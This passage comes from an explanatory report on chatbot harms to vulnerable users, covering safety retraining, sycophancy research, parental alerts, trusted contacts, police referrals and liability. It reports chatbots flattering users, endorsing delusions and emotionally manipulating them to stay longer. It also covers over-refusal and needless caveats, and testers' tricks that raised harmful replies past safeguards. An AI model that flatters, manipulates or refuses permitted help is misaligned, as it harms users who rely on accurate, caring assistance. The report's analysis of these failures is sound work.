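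*Coroners' findings.* A coroner can examine the evidence and decide what contributed to a death, whereas the AIID can only record what people allege. Edmund Gritt concluded in *Leo Barber* (2025) that a website had probably contributed to a boy's suicide. Police could investigate the boy's online activity only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. The case did not involve a chatbot, but an inquest into a chatbot user's death could have the same difficulty getting access to accounts. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the coroner at another inquest, which heard evidence of ChatGPT use, said he was concerned about AI but felt unable to act because of its growing scope.

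### The comparison with medicines

Medicines regulators also have to look for harms that trials were too small to reveal. After a drug goes on sale, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, and manufacturers generally must pass on those they learn of. A report doesn't prove the drug caused the effect, so analysts look for effects that are reported unusually often, then use prescription and hospital records to test whether the drug is the cause.

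One common check compares the share of reports about a drug that mention a side effect with the share for other drugs, so it doesn't require knowing how many people take the drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 80 of 4,000 reports about its rivals. The shares are 6% and 2%, a ratio of three, which would justify an investigation. But the difference could also arise because news stories about the first chatbot had prompted its users to report delusions.

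No comparable system exists for chatbots. In Psychiatric Times (2025), psychiatrists complained that technology companies don't track adverse effects carefully or report them openly. Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting laws only in the EU, California and New York as of May 2026, and all were narrow.

Copying the system for monitoring medicines would not be enough, because a drug's formula rarely changes, while a company can alter a chatbot within days and keep its name. By the time enough reports accumulate, the version they describe may be gone. Reports would at least have to record the model and the date. Drug monitoring also builds on trials done before sale, which general-purpose chatbots don't have to go through.

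The comparison with drugs holds up better against the objection that harm among chatbot users proves nothing because troubled people seek out chatbots. People who take antidepressants are also at higher risk of suicide before they start treatment. Drug researchers can address this by comparing similar patients on different drugs, and AI researchers could compare similar people using different chatbots.

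Chatbots should be easier to monitor than drugs in one respect, because an AI company can keep a record of every message, while a drug company doesn't know whether a patient took the tablets. But the AI company usually doesn't know what happened to the user afterwards, which may be recorded in a hospital's or coroner's files.

### Sharing conversations without exposing users

Companies can reasonably object that users never agreed to let researchers read their conversations. Removing names may not make the conversations anonymous, since the combination of a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce could identify someone. The conversations also contain other people's secrets. One Reddit user in Rowe and colleagues' data had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot and was terrified that the chats would leak, even after deleting them. If users expect outsiders to read what they write,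 some may stop confiding in chatbots or asking them for help.

Researchers take similar precautions with their own data. Moore and colleagues will not release their logs in full, and Rowe and colleagues plan to publish only summaries of posts, so that nobody can find the originals by searching for a phrase.

Moore and colleagues propose that companies put anonymised records of adverse events in secure repositories, open to independent researchers and public health authorities. These would include borderline cases with no reported harm, which might reveal early warning signs. The Stanford testimony suggests a trusted third-party evaluator, alongside or instead of public reporting by companies. The Human Line Project's arrangement with King's College London is a small working example. The group removed identifiers before sending the reports, and the agreement limited their use to one non-commercial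 study.

When users are anonymous, researchers can't find out whether they later went into hospital. An independent body could link chat logs to medical records for users who consent, then give researchers only the statistical results. It would also need a random sample of ordinary conversations, not just those that the companies' own software had flagged.

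## Changing how the model responds

Developers can change a chatbot before they have complete records of harm. Many of the risk factors described so far are things the model writes, such as endorsements of a delusion or offers to replace a user's friends, and developers can train or instruct it to write something else.

### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can start by writing a specification of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A specification might state that the model should support users' relationships with other people. This would apply when Ruth, the invented widow, asks a chatbot whether she should stop answering her sister's calls. Writing a specification doesn't change the model by itself, but the people who train and test the model can use it as their goal.

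The developer can then add training examples. A psychologist might draft a reply that sympathises with Ruth about the nightly calls and suggests two a week, and the model learns to imitate many replies like it. The developer can also change the reward used in training. Raters who pick the reply they like better tend to favour agreement. If the reward depends instead on whether a reply follows the specification, training should favour replies that keep Ruth in touch with her sister.

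A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A developer can rewrite these instructions much faster than it can retrain the model, but another company that builds a product on the same model can leave them out.

Finally, software can detect a sensitive message and pass the conversation to a different model. This helps only if the software notices the message and the second model handles it better. A model that reasons at length before answering does not always do better. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, GPT-5 Thinking scored 46.6% on hard mental health conversations, while the quicker GPT-5 Instant scored 94.4% after an update in October 2025.

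### How OpenAI retrained GPT-5

That update is the best-documented attempt to change how a chatbot responds to people in distress. OpenAI first made some goals in its Model Spec more explicit. Under these goals, ChatGPT should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, respond safely to possible delusion or mania, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. Staff then wrote detailed guides, which they call taxonomies, describing good and bad responses in such conversations.

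More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI over several months by writing ideal responses, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI retrained the model, released it on 3 October and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

In a sample conversation showing how the company wanted the model to respond, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model acknowledges the fear but states plainly that no aircraft can do this. It suggests calming exercises, then asks whether the user would feel able to talk to a doctor, friend or relative. The chatbots in the delusional spirals described earlier often added to the user's theory instead.

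The table gives OpenAI's results. The first two columns of figures show how often each version of GPT-5 complied with the taxonomies on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. The last two show how much bad responses fell, first in real use since August, as estimated by OpenAI, and then when clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

| Conversations about | August version | October version | Fall in real use | Fall from GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
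|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | about 80% | 42% |

OpenAI wrote the rules for this test, used them to train the model, chose the conversations and had its own software grade the answers. The scores therefore measure how well the model learned OpenAI's rules, but not whether the rules are right or whether users fared better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the tests around cases that existing models were handling badly. The August version was bound to score poorly, so the rise from 27% to 92% exaggerates the improvement in ordinary use.

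The clinicians' ratings are less encouraging. OpenAI had already reported that the August version of GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the October version should have improved more over GPT-4o than over the August version. The clinicians found the opposite. They may have seen harder conversations or applied stricter standards. They also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so 92% compliance with the taxonomies doesn't mean that a given clinician would approve of 92% of the answers.

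Even so, the improvement was probably real. The clinicians and the software both found improvement in all three areas. The later GPT-5.4 also behaved far better than GPT-4o in DelusionEval, a test that OpenAI did not create.

### Results since then

A new model can lose some of the progress made with its predecessor. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on OpenAI's mental health test, down from 94.4% for the October model, so the failure rate roughly doubled. The score on emotional reliance fell from 98.6% to 94.5%.

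OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation of difficult requests. It improved significantly in conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also trained the model on stricter rules for users under 18, which say it should not engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

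Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, shows how much a model's responses can depend on run-time instructions. Anthropic's policy experts described users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and Claude Opus 4.6 played those users in multi-turn conversations. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of the conversations without a system prompt, and throughout 94% with the one from Anthropic's consumer app. The margins of error are 14 and seven percentage points respectively, so the improvement is clear but its size is uncertain. The same change improved Claude Opus 5's result from 69% to 90%.

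The instructions also let Anthropic correct problems shortly before launch. Its reviewers noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm is an effective way to cope, or endorsed a user's fears about seeking help. The company added a line steering the model away from describing self-harm as effective, which partly solved the problem. It had used the same method in June, when it found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse at discussing suicide and self-harm.

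The drawback is that other companies' products don't automatically include these instructions. If a start-up builds a companion chatbot on Fable 5.1 and only instructs it to have a charming personality, its behaviour may be closer to the 60% than to the 94%. Anthropic encourages such companies to add comparable safeguards. Training is a more reliable remedy because it changes the model that every product uses.

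The two companies' scores can't show which has the safer chatbot, because each wrote its own test and grading rules.

### Asking instead of telling

The user's wording also affects how much a model agrees. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK's AISI, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They used a language model to turn each question into ten claims, half affirming the idea and half denying it. Some claims were plain statements, while others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", or attributed the belief to "the user".

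GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts. Two LLM judges scored the answers from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, including flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement. Answers to questions scored close to zero. Answers to claims scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points out of 15. The models were more sycophantic when the user expressed a belief than when the user made a plain statement, and slightly more sycophantic still when the user was "convinced". They were also more sycophantic when the prompt said "I" than when it said "the user".

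Some of this gap may come from how the study measured sycophancy. A bare question contains no opinion to agree with, so an answer has fewer ways to score badly. But this can't explain why the models agreed more with confident users than with hesitant ones who made the same claim.

Dubois and colleagues then tested whether rewording a claim as a question would reduce sycophancy. Either the answering model reworded the claim before responding, or a separate model reworded it and passed on only the question. Their estimates imply that a plain instruction not to be sycophantic cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by a factor of about 1.9, rewording by the same model by 2.6, and rewording by a separate model by 5.4. The separate model probably worked best because the answering model never saw how sure the user was.

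Simply telling a model not to be sycophantic can also overcorrect. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on disputes in which one party was the user. Given this instruction, GPT-4.1 became biased against the user, while a small Qwen model still heavily favoured them.

Users can apply the finding by asking "Is my sister being unfair?" instead of saying that she is. But the people who would benefit most are already convinced, so they have little reason to ask. Developers can have software reword statements as questions, but this may remove something important. If someone writes "I'm certain nobody would miss me", a model that receives only the question "Would anybody miss the user?" may overlook the despair.

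The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* tested single messages written by software, on topics with no clearly correct answer. It also notes that some validation may be appropriate in real conversations. These results don't show that rewording would interrupt a delusional spiral that has lasted for weeks.

### Warmth and accuracy

People often soften the truth to avoid hurting someone they care about. Language models learn from human writing, so training a model to sound caring might also make it less likely to contradict the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the rewritten conversations.

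The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

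The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, so the training process alone does not explain the errors. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that instructions to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect in two models.

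Making a chatbot colder to improve its accuracy could harm users in other ways. Someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may stop reading a curt answer before reaching the helpline number. In the loneliness experiments described earlier, a caring chatbot also gave much more relief than a formal one. The accuracy study couldn't measure such harms because it involved no users.

The trade-off may also be avoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the models' style without specifically teaching them to disagree kindly. OpenAI's sample reply about the aircraft is warm and still contradicts the delusion. Developers could train models on many replies like this, then test them with users who are both sad and mistaken, because the warm models did badly with those users.

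OpenAI's October update may have had a small drawback of this kind. On a test of short factual questions, the new model's accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI doesn't explain these changes, which may be unrelated to the model's manner.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could be less reliable in long exchanges. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

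OpenAI says parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. This is probably partly because a model bases each reply on the text so far, and the developer's instructions become a smaller share of that text as the user's ideas and the model's own replies accumulate. In the logs of delusional spirals, a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion was much more likely to do so again. Users' counterarguments probably contribute too. Dubois and colleagues cite research in which models readily gave in to incorrect ones.

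A model can score lower on long conversations even when no such decay occurs. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.3% of single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, compared with 60% of whole conversations. But a longer conversation offers more chances to fail. If a model handled each reply well 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get through ten replies without a mistake only 60% of the time.

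DelusionEval provides better evidence of decay. A longer conversation history before the same message made models worse at discouraging self-harm. Anthropic's reviewers also saw Fable 5.1 relax limits it had set earlier in a conversation.

OpenAI built a test from long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, and reported in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable on it. The company did not specify whether this was a share of replies or of conversations, which matters given the arithmetic above. Classifiers can check each reply separately and block a dangerous one, however long the conversation has lasted. But OpenAI admitted that its classifiers sometimes let such replies through because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

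For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has also tested what it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. If a user mentions a suicide plan on Monday and asks about the height of a bridge on Tuesday, the model can connect the two. But someone who has recovered, or who was only researching a novel, may keep getting guarded answers without knowing why.

### How far a chatbot should push back

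A chatbot can go along with something dangerous, but it can also refuse or lecture someone with a reasonable question. A nurse may need to know which painkillers are most dangerous in an overdose. A man whose brother killed himself may want to talk about the death without receiving a helpline number in every reply.

Refusal rates capture only some of the ways that safeguards can make a model less helpful. With the instructions in Anthropic's app, Fable 5.1 refused only 0.45% of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, and without them it refused none. These figures leave out replies that answer the question but add too many warnings. OpenAI also tested for excessive or judgemental caveats, and found fewer in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessors. Anthropic reported much less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5, but qualified this with a note about "wet blanket" responses.

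The main argument for restraint is that adults are entitled to decide what they discuss and what kind of chatbot they talk to. Given the choice, many pick a sycophantic one, as Ibrahim and colleagues found in the experiments on relationships described earlier. But the researchers also asked 228 other people how important various kinds of support were to them when they wanted advice. They valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, and information about equally from both. So after a pleasant chat, users may choose a chatbot that they would not want on reflection.

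It is also hard to define which responses protect users. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to give a dose for injecting an illegal drug but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and marked down many replies with this kind of detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Yet someone who is going to inject anyway may be safer with the advice. Similarly, clinicians disagree about substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, and research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm, so Anthropic instructs Claude not to recommend them.

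As a compromise, OpenAI trains models to be as helpful as they can within safety limits, for example by giving a general answer that leaves out dangerous details. A chatbot can also disagree without refusing to help. It can tell a man that his restaurant will probably lose money, then help him write the business plan. Respect for his autonomy is a good reason to help him, but it doesn't justify flattering him, because he needs accurate information to decide for himself.

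This approach is less suitable when a crisis or illness may be impairing the user's judgement, which the model has to infer from text. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. It warned that ChatGPT might take this as play and encourage it. The model should tell the user to sleep before driving, even if it is far from certain that they mean it, because someone could die if it wrongly assumes they are joking, whereas wrongly assuming they are ill may annoy them. But it shouldn't treat every excited user as manic, because people who feel misjudged may stop telling the chatbot how they are.

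## Safeguards built into the product

Some safeguards have to come from the app around a model, however well the model is trained. An app can estimate a user's age, limit their hours of use, show them a helpline or alert someone they know. OpenAI has added several such features to ChatGPT since September 2025, and outsiders have tested some of them.

### Estimating a user's age

A company can try to determine a user's age by asking for a birthdate, inferring age from how the person uses the product, or checking a document such as a driving licence. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), written for a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, calls these methods attestation, estimation and verification. OpenAI uses attestation and estimation to decide who gets the teen version of ChatGPT, which has stricter rules and break reminders. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says users get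 this version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the software estimates that they are under 18. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that an adult birthdate on the account does not override the estimate.

Software that estimates age will put some adults in the teen version and some teenagers in the adult one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and that the software recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. The teen version would then have 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of its users would be adults, and ten teenagers would be in the adult version. Requiring stronger evidence that a user is under 18 would misplace fewer adults but miss more teenagers.

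Adults mistaken for teens lose access to things they are entitled to. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would give teens less practical information about weapons, even when a question appears harmless (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). A teacher mistaken for a teen because she often asks about homework might then get no help cleaning her hunting rifle. She could correct the mistake by proving her age, but she would have to give an identity document to someone, possibly the company that also stores her private conversations.

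The Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teen account in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* and found gaps in age checks and delays in enforcement. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to including the error rates of its age estimates.

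### Parental controls and alerts

A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory, but can't read the teenager's conversations. If software and then human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may send the parent an email, text or push notification with only the information needed to keep the teenager safe, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

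Testers have repeatedly found these alerts late or missing. In an early test by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, they often arrived more than 24 hours after the conversation. The group's Youth AI Safety Institute tried over 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched in August 2026. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but some other protections got worse. The system sent two alerts across 450 of the prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes these findings, partly because alerts can take hours to activate on newly linked accounts.

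The campaign group CCDH published similar results in November. Its researchers posed as children in crisis, and OpenAI failed to notify the parents in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). CCDH judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, rising to 82% when the testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. These percentages come from the group's own test and don't measure how often children ordinarily see harmful responses. One of the responses was a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old, which would be unacceptable even if it were rare.

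The alerts also cover only some dangers. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had people use a child's account to discuss seven kinds of risky topic while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox. Conversations about physical harm, pornography and some health questions occasionally triggered alerts, but those about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations never did. ChatGPT also refused harmless questions, such as ones about anatomy homework or how to avoid getting hacked, without alerting parents. Real children might have got different results because a language model wrote the original prompts, and the email system may have lost some alerts.

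A parent who receives no alerts may conclude that nothing is wrong. An alert can also do harm, for instance if a girl is distressed because her father is violent and he is the linked parent. None of these tests followed real families, so they don't show whether a timely alert prevents harm.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some products display a notice that the user is talking to an AI, at the start of a conversation or every few hours, and some US states now require one. The notice can help people who don't know. The RealityTest survey found that most people in its UK sample had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human.

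A notice that the chatbot is an AI probably helps less when people are already attached to it. Participants in the UK AI Security Institute's month-long trial knew they were talking to an AI, and many became attached to it anyway. In the delusional spirals described earlier, most users thought the chatbot was a conscious machine, not a human, so the notice would not have contradicted their belief.

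A reminder might also hurt the user. The woman whose companion Alaric stopped sending her poems took the change as a sign that it might not care about her, and thousands of Reddit users grieved when a company altered or withdrew their companions. Neither case involved a reminder, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a sudden impersonal message could feel like rejection. The risk is probably greatest just after someone has confided that they want to die, which a timer can't detect. It would be better to trigger the reminder by something the user writes, such as a question about whether the chatbot loves them, and the product could hold it back during a crisis.

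### Breaks, time limits and memory

ChatGPT reminds teenagers to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours. It may also suggest a break to adults after extended use. Users can ignore these reminders, and many people at risk will never see one. For example, a teenager who discusses suicide for 40 minutes every night would not reach the 90-minute threshold.

Quiet hours are harder to ignore because ChatGPT becomes unavailable. But a teenager can still open another chatbot, and one in danger at two in the morning loses whatever help ChatGPT would have offered. People in the deactivation experiment became slightly less lonely, which is some indirect evidence for firm limits. However, they were adults who had agreed to give up all AI assistants, which is very different from a teenager losing one app overnight.

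Turning off memory may help interrupt a delusional spiral, but it seems less useful against attachment, since access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference in the UK trial. Without memory, a chatbot may also miss a danger that only becomes clear across several conversations.

A memory setting controls what the chatbot can recall, but the company may store more. The blogger Markus Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that Character.AI is in bankruptcy and that one would-be buyer has bid $10 million for assets including the app and the stored records of people's conversations. The bid reportedly depends on transferring those records without asking users again. If so, teenagers' private chats could go to a company they have never heard of.

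### Referral to a crisis line

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK, or an online directory of helplines elsewhere. The referral fails if the model doesn't detect the danger or the user doesn't call. ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg the 988 number, but nobody knows whether she called it.

The tests described earlier check whether a chatbot offers help, but they don't measure whether anyone gets it. A company could learn more by adding a button that dials the helpline and counting how often people press it. It could then randomly vary the wording to see which version leads more people to call. It would still need the helpline's cooperation to find out whether callers got through.

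### How a trusted contact works

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a further option that OpenAI began offering adults in May 2026. Suppose Ruth, the invented widow, names her sister as her trusted contact in ChatGPT's settings. Her sister has a week to accept the invitation. If she declines, Ruth can choose another adult.

Months later, Ruth writes that she has been saving up her tablets. If OpenAI's software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her sister. It encourages her to contact her sister and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, her sister gets an email, text or app notification.

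The message says that Ruth "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages her sister to check in, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. Her sister can open more details and learn that the conversation involved suicide, but OpenAI does not send her a transcript.

Because ChatGPT warns Ruth first, she may call her sister before anyone else contacts her. The warning could also make Ruth stop writing or remove her sister as a contact, which users can do at any time. Her sister may be asleep when the message comes. Another user's contact may be the problem, such as a husband who was kind when she named him but has since become controlling.

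The main weakness is that people have to sign up in advance. Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT to keep everything private, might well have declined. The feature is more likely to reach people who already accept that someone else should know.

Staffing could also be a problem. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 2% of them had a trusted contact and each review took ten minutes (both invented figures), the reviews would take 5,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 125 people, not counting false alarms. The Pulitzer Center has described a tiny review team that can't keep up.

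OpenAI justifies the feature with expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. That makes the idea plausible, but a text message prompted by a company's software is not a close friendship. The announcement contains no evidence that the feature prevents suicide attempts. To test it, OpenAI could first ask contacts whether the warning was accurate and whether they reached the person. It could also invite randomly chosen users to sign up and, with their consent, compare their later medical records with those of similar users who got no invitation.

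### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI also looks for users who may harm others. Its software flags a conversation or account, and a trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Threats to others are private too, but the company has to weigh the user's privacy against the life of someone who may not know they are in danger. Another reason not to refer self-harm cases is that a suicidal person who expects the police to come may stop confiding in anyone. The drawback was that when an adult ignored the helpline number ChatGPT gave them, nobody else found out.

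Alerts to parents and trusted contacts have since partly filled this gap. OpenAI's April 2026 policy still mentions the police only for harm to others. In the most serious cases of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user to seek emergency help.

People can also report a harmful reply, but they may not get a response. In CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and submitted 20 reports through OpenAI's reporting form for the European Union. They received no response to 19 of them.

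### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, according to DW. The case shows how hard it is to decide when a company should act on what a user writes, although the deaths are not user harm because the victims were not harmed through their own use of a chatbot.

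In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a user's conversations that described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. About a dozen employees reviewed them, and some wanted to tell the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a summary of press reports by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. OpenAI banned the account but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

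The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ChatGPT ban by using a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). A ban may show a user that their behavior is unacceptable, but it doesn't make them less dangerous, and it can leave the company knowing less about what they do next.

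OpenAI told reporters that it avoids reporting people too readily because it can be distressing when police turn up at someone's home, according to SeekYourSounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*. Real attackers are so rare that a low threshold would mostly send officers to people who aren't planning attacks, such as novelists, gamers and angry teenagers. In this case, though, a dozen people had already read the conversations and some were alarmed, so the volume of flags had not kept staff from checking this one. No one can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented the shooting in February.

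OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

OpenAI's criteria are now more flexible, so reviewers can refer a case even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. The company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can judge whether the threshold is now too low or too high. On 30 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone keeps fixating on violence.

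In an earlier referral, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and banned him from approaching the boy. The referral may have saved the boy's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter because a chatbot can encourage a violent fantasy or treat it as a story.

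The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* supports regulating chatbots in Canada but warns against focusing on reports to the police. It argues that this focus would raise constitutional and privacy concerns and neglect how companies design their products. The warning is fair, because police can respond only after someone has written something alarming.

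### Designs that make it harder to leave

Some products include features that work against the safeguards. For example, a woman tells her companion chatbot that she needs to sleep, and it replies that it had been hoping to tell her something. She asks what it is and stays another half hour. All the companion platforms in the audit De Freitas cites used this kind of emotional manipulation. General-purpose assistants can prolong conversations more mildly, such as by ending every answer with an offer to do something else. JCOTS lists prolonging conversations and weak ways to disengage among the design features associated with emotional and relational risks.

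A companion app can make more money if its characters plead with users who try to say goodbye. Suppose an app has a million subscribers who pay $10 a month, and 10% cancel each month. If the pleading reduces cancellations to 9%, the company keeps 10,000 more subscribers, worth $100,000 a month, and the gain grows if the effect lasts. Even a company that doesn't intend to manipulate users could end up with a character that makes them feel guilty, if it tries several versions and keeps the one with the fewest cancellations.

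The incentive to prolong conversations is weaker for a subscription assistant, because each extra message uses computing power without bringing in more money. Advertising strengthens the incentive, because longer conversations have room for more adverts. OpenAI says its goal is not to hold people's attention. A good test of such a claim is whether a company would keep a break reminder that worked so well that people cancelled their subscriptions.

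JCOTS sees no meaningful difference for policy between companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design features. This is right for crisis referrals, since a suicidal person may confide in either and the assistants have far more users. But some safeguards are harder to apply to companion chatbots. Software may not be able to tell whether a threat of suicide comes from the user or from a character in the story, and reminding users that they are talking to a program interrupts the experience the company sells.

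In 2025 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teens and considered it safer than chatbots built to play characters or romantic partners, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. By October 2026 Common Sense Media's institute had rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The two ratings cover different versions of the product, but parents can't assume that an assistant is safe just because it isn't marketed as a companion.

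### Who should control the safeguards

Adults have a strong claim to decide how they use a chatbot. A widower who enjoys an hour's conversation every evening may find break reminders insulting, and a novelist may not want a helpline number every time a character despairs. JCOTS recommends protective default settings that users can change. Such defaults work well for reminders and time limits, which mostly affect the person who sets them.

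Letting users control their own limits works less well when their judgement is impaired. Someone in a manic episode may turn off every limit because they feel wonderful. One solution is to let people make binding choices while they are well, such as quiet hours that take a day to cancel. Naming a trusted contact is partly such a choice, but a user can undo it during a crisis. A delay before removal would make it more reliable, though it would need an exception for someone whose contact has become abusive.

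A safeguard can also drive people to AI systems with fewer safeguards. Someone who fears that a reviewer will read their messages can run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can review the conversation or alert anyone. The open-weight models tested in EUDAIMONIA also broke its rules for sociable chatbots much more often than OpenAI's latest models did.

Whether a safeguard does more good than harm depends partly on how many people leave because of it. Suppose, hypothetically, that it reduces the share of users who receive a dangerous reply from 2% to 1%, and that 6% receive one on the service that people switch to. The safeguard protects people overall if fewer than a fifth of them leave. The relevant figure is the share of users in distress who leave, and they may be much more likely to do so than other users if they think the chatbot will report them.

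## Legal duties and liability of providers

A company can remove a safeguard it added voluntarily. Lawmakers can require safeguards in advance, and courts can make a provider pay after somebody is harmed. In the United States, lawsuits came before the earliest chatbot statutes, which took effect only in late 2025.

### The main grounds for a lawsuit

Product liability makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove the company was careless. In California, they can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits, or that it lacked an adequate warning. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, make the first of these arguments against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could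 Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Negligence is a separate claim that the company failed to take reasonable care.

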